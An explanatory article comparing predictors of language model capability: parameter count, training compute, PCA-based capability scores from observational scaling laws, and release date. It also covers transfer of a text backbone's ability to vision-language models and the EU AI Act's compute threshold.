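Total parameter count is a reasonable guide to how many obscure facts a model can recall, but models of the same size can differ widely on most other tests. For text-only language models, scores on some standard tests predict scores on others better than size does. Some evidence suggests that a language model's text scores also predict how well it will do as the backbone of a vision-language model.

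### How observational scaling laws work

An ordinary scaling law requires researchers to train many models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used 77 existing text-only models from 21 families instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Make a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each of eight benchmarks. These cover academic knowledge, common sense, maths, programming, truthfulness and several languages.
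2. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Each combination is called a component.
3. For each family, fit a straight line relating the components to the logarithm of training compute.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve that turns the components into a score on a new benchmark.

Step 2 works because benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together. One component, roughly a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The top three together accounted for about 97%, so three numbers describe a model's eight scores almost completely. The second component mainly reflects maths and code, and the third mainly programming.

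Steps 3 and 4 can be written as

S = θ × log C + ν

accuracy = σ(β · S + α)

S is the set of three component values and C is the training compute. The constants θ and ν are specific to each model family, while α and β are specific to the new benchmark. Within each family, the main component closely followed a line (R² above 0.9), but the line differed between families. In Ruan and colleagues' data, Falcon-180B used 11 times as much training compute as Qwen1.5-14B but scored about the same on the MMLU exam (69.6% versus 69.4%).

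To make families comparable, the team converts each model's capabilities into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match them. For a task of unscrambling words, the fitted curve is

accuracy = σ(2.00 × log₁₀ C* − 6.11)

where C* is this equivalent compute in units of 10²¹ operations. Llama 2 7B took 84 units, which gives a predicted accuracy of 9%. Llama 2 70B took 840, which gives 44%. A model from another family gets the same prediction as the Llama 2 model it matches, however much compute it actually used.

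Predicting a new score needs only steps 1, 2 and 4, so the method also works for closed models whose size and compute are secret. Ruan and colleagues used it to predict how well GPT-4 would perform on multi-step agent tasks, based only on weaker models. Programming scores weighed heavily in that prediction.

### How it compared with size and compute

To test the method, the team fitted its curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of 30 models trained with more. On tasks that other researchers had called emergent, the three components gave much better predictions than training compute, and parameter count gave the worst. The team also published its formulas before another 20 models came out, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the formulas predicted those models' scores reasonably well.

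Compute predicted the average score fairly well across many tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult text puzzles. The team suggests that averaging cancels out much of the noise in individual tasks. The components' advantage over compute is therefore probably greatest for predicting a single task.

Two models from the same data illustrate why size and compute can mislead:

| | BLOOM | Phi-2 |
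|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 176 billion | 2.7 billion |
| Training compute (operations) | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 30.9% | 57.9% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 76.4% | 74.9% |
| XWinograd (several languages) | 73.6% | 52.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.2% | 49.4% |

BLOOM has 65 times as many parameters and took 17 times as much compute, but Phi-2 did far better on academic subjects and programming. BLOOM did far better on the multilingual test, so a single capability score would hide an important difference between these two. (The compute figure for Phi-2 also leaves out the work other models did to write some of its training data.)

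The capability score will be too high if a developer's training data included the benchmark questions or many similar ones, a weakness that parameter count doesn't have. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't account for leaked questions.

### Problems with the first version

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* that the 2024 method, with its family-specific lines, in effect gives every pairing of a family and a benchmark its own coefficient, which makes the model hard to interpret and leads to poor fits and weak predictions. This criticism applies to forecasts from compute but not to predictions of one benchmark from others, which don't use the family lines.

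Their own model has fewer constants:

ability = family's starting level + β × (size, training tokens)

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(λ · ability + b)

Ability is a short list of skills, such as maths and following instructions. Model families share the same slopes β and differ only in their starting level. The constant g is the score from guessing, and λ and b describe the benchmark. Certain benchmarks must each measure only one skill, so that the skills have a clear meaning.

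Cai and colleagues applied this to hundreds of models and 12 benchmarks and found that separate patterns for each skill described the data better than one overall law. Their method also gives a range for each prediction, which is useful for a new family, whose starting level is unknown until someone tests one of its models. But the assumption that families share slopes is a strong one. Bu and colleagues' loss curves fell at quite different rates in different families, and if skills behave the same way, forecasts for much larger models could be badly wrong.

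In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examines whether the components measure abilities at all. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Kearns analyzes scores for 4,395 open models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard subtasks and identifies two problems with PCA.

The main component always explained at least 73% of the variation in scores, but it partly reflects model size. In one typical fit, it had an R² of 0.53 with the logarithm of parameter count. PCA also treats every difference in scores as a difference in ability, even when prompt wording or answer format caused it.

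Kearns proposes a model in which size affects several abilities, the abilities affect the scores, and each subtask has its own error. To compare methods, Kearns held out one subtask at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. The next step was to fit the held-out scores of the weakest 80% of models and predict those of the strongest 20%. These are the average squared errors, on a transformed scale:

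| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Kearns's model | 1.156 |
| Ruan and colleagues' components | 1.473 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.561 |

Parameter count was the worst predictor on all 19 subtasks. The difference between the other two methods isn't statistically significant (p = 0.64), and one subtask, on sequences of events, accounts for about 70% of it. Kearns's objections to PCA are reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show that addressing them improves predictions.

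The results also suggest that the main component is more than a proxy for size. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64, and was still 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from size. Models that were unusually good for their size on one subtask therefore tended to be unusually good for their size on others.

### Predicting a vision-language model from its backbone

All of this evidence comes from text-only models. The closest multimodal test is *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained over 150 vision-language models built on 34 language backbones. The backbones had between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters and came from seven families, including Qwen3, Falcon3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2.

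Every model had the same late-fusion design, with a vision encoder of about 400 million parameters, and the same training recipe. The team first trained only the projector, on about 5 million samples, and then the full model on about 12 million. Differences between models trained on equal data should therefore come mainly from the backbone.

The team scored each backbone on text benchmarks, merged and filtered from over 200 subsets to 40, and used PCA to reduce the scores to three components. The capability score S is a weighted combination of these components. The weights are fitted to best predict the vision-language results, so S emphasises the text abilities associated with good performance on images.

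The formula for average accuracy on 35 multimodal benchmarks is

P = A × S + B × ln D + P₀, with B = B₀ − Bₘ × S

Its terms are as follows:

- P is the vision-language model's average accuracy.
- A × S is the transfer term, which measures how much of the backbone's text ability carries over.
- B × ln D is the absorption term, the gain from training on D billion multimodal tokens. Each doubling of D adds the same amount.
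- Bₘ makes that gain smaller for stronger backbones.
- P₀ is a constant baseline, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing.

For backbones without instruction tuning, the fitted values are A = 0.212, B₀ = 0.0160 and Bₘ = 0.0078. An average backbone has an S of about zero, so doubling its multimodal data adds about 1.1 points. Raising S by 0.1 adds about 1.9 points at 12.5 billion tokens. Among the smaller backbones, S ranged from about −0.37 to 0.34, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 14 points, far more than a few doublings of the data would add.

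The relative importance of text ability and training data depends on the task. When Li and colleagues fitted four groups of benchmarks separately, text ability carried over most strongly to general questions about images (A = 0.322, compared with 0.228 for documents). Extra training data helped most with documents, where each doubling added about 1.8 points. Someone building a model to read receipts should therefore give more weight to training data than the overall average suggests.

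### How strong the multimodal evidence is

The most striking result concerns loss. The team first fitted the usual formula, with parameter count N for the backbone and D for multimodal data. It then replaced N with the capability score:

L = A × e^(−αS) + B/D^β + E

The constants have new values here. S rises with the logarithm of compute, so a power law in compute becomes an exponential in S. The average error in fitting the loss fell 77%, from 0.0383 to 0.0087.

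This comparison covers at most six backbones, all of them Falcon3 or Llama 3.2 base models. The weights in S also give the new formula two extra constants to adjust, and the team measured the error on the same runs it used for the fit, so some improvement was likely even if S were no better than N. But extra constants can't fix a formula that uses only N and D. Llama-3.2-3B and Falcon3-3B are almost the same size and had clearly different losses after the same multimodal training, so any such formula has to be wrong about at least one of them.

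The accuracy formula had a harder test, which was to predict results for two versions of Qwen2.5-72B. The team had fitted it to 32 backbones, the largest dense one with 10 billion parameters, and its average error on those was 1.29 points. At 12.5 billion multimodal tokens, its predictions for Qwen2.5-72B were off by 1.92 points for the base version and 0.70 for the instruction-tuned one. Those are good predictions for a backbone seven times larger, but two versions of one model provide little more evidence than one would.

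The same test only weakly supports the idea that strong backbones gain less from more data. Removing Bₘ raised the error over the whole training run from 2.06 to 2.37 points for the base version and from 0.39 to 0.48 for the other.

Li and colleagues also left out Qwen3, DeepSeek, Falcon3 and Gemma 2 in turn and predicted each from the remaining families. Charts show that most predictions were close, with a few noticeable misses. The paper compares S with parameter count as a predictor of accuracy in the same way. Parameter count captured the broad trend but extrapolated less well than S to 72 billion parameters. Without error figures for this comparison, it's hard to tell how much less accurate a developer's predictions would be if they used size instead.

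The team checked whether the prediction relied mainly on a few text benchmarks that closely resemble the multimodal ones. When they removed every text benchmark with a rank correlation above 0.9 with any multimodal benchmark, the average error for the 72B models rose from 1.23 to 1.57 points, so the prediction doesn't depend mainly on near-duplicates.

The individual benchmark weights are less reliable. Some are negative, so a higher text score lowers the predicted multimodal score, and the paper suggests that some developers have optimised their models for those text tests. But the most negative weight, for a test of true-or-false logic, became positive in four of six repeat fits with different benchmarks or model families. Only six of the 40 benchmarks had consistently negative weights, and something other than optimisation could explain these.

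The law's coefficients also differ between model families. When each family was fitted separately, A ranged from 0.246 for Qwen3 to 0.361 for Llama, but Bₘ was also about twice as large for Llama, which offsets part of that difference. At 12.5 billion multimodal tokens, the fits imply that the same advantage in text ability has about 30% more effect in a Llama backbone than in a Qwen3 one, and this gap shrinks with more data. The Llama fit uses only four backbones of two sizes.

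All the models use late fusion and start from the same encoder, so the results generalise across families of language backbone but don't show whether the formula holds for early fusion, larger encoders or different numbers of visual tokens. Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B share a language model, so they would get the same S despite having very different encoders. The formula also can't predict gains from a higher token limit, like InternVL3.5-8B's on V* Bench.

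The link between text and multimodal scores is looser when developers use their own recipes. Across 17 released vision-language models, Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.79 between average text and average multimodal scores. This is close to the 0.76 between size and score in the colour study described earlier, although the models and tests were different. The errors in the controlled experiments were very small partly because everything else was kept the same.

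### Choosing between the predictors

The four candidates differ in the information they need and when it becomes available:

| Predictor | What one must know | When it is available | How far it extrapolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Total and active parameters | Before training | Fairly well within a family, poorly between families |
| Training compute | Active parameters and training tokens | Before training, if the budget is fixed | Far within a family for loss, less reliably for benchmark scores |
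| Capability score | Results on a shared set of benchmarks | After training the model or its backbone | To new families and larger backbones in the tests so far |
| Release date | The date | At release | Only as a rough average, and differently for each ability |

Training compute usually predicts capability better than size because it also reflects the amount of training data. But it doesn't account for how well a model family uses that compute, and forecasts can fail even within one family. Ruan and colleagues used smaller models from Qwen1.5 and OPT (an older family from Meta) to predict the performance of larger models in the same family. For each family, the forecast was accurate on one task and inaccurate on another.

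Of the four predictors, a capability score is the best supported for comparing finished models from different families, partly because it predicts benchmark scores from other benchmark scores. It does little to explain why a model is good, and a developer can't use it to forecast the performance of a backbone that doesn't exist yet. It can help a developer choose which existing backbones to try, because testing a backbone on text takes much less compute than building a vision-language model around it.

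Neither study tested release date as a predictor. Release date is a proxy for better data and methods, but also for the practice with test formats that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured, and it is almost no help in predicting how well a model recalls obscure facts.

Before training, a developer can combine these predictors, using a new model's compute budget and the scores of smaller models in the same family to forecast its capability. A buyer choosing between finished models can instead compare their scores on tests that resemble the intended use.

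### Compute and parameters in the EU AI Act

Regulators also have to choose between these measures. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, including those with "high impact capabilities". The passage of Article 51 that Kearns quotes allows "indicators and benchmarks" to be used in evaluating those capabilities.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The European Commission can also designate other models using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include parameter count, training data, compute, types of input and output, benchmark results and number of users. A high parameter count can therefore support a designation, but it doesn't create the presumption.

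By the 6ND estimate, a dense model with 405 billion parameters would cross the threshold after about 4 trillion training tokens, and one with 31 billion after about 54 trillion. A compute threshold is practical because a developer can tell in advance whether a planned model will cross it. Its weakness is that models with similar scores can differ more than tenfold in training compute, as Falcon-180B and Qwen1.5-14B do. If training methods keep improving, models below a fixed threshold will also become more capable.
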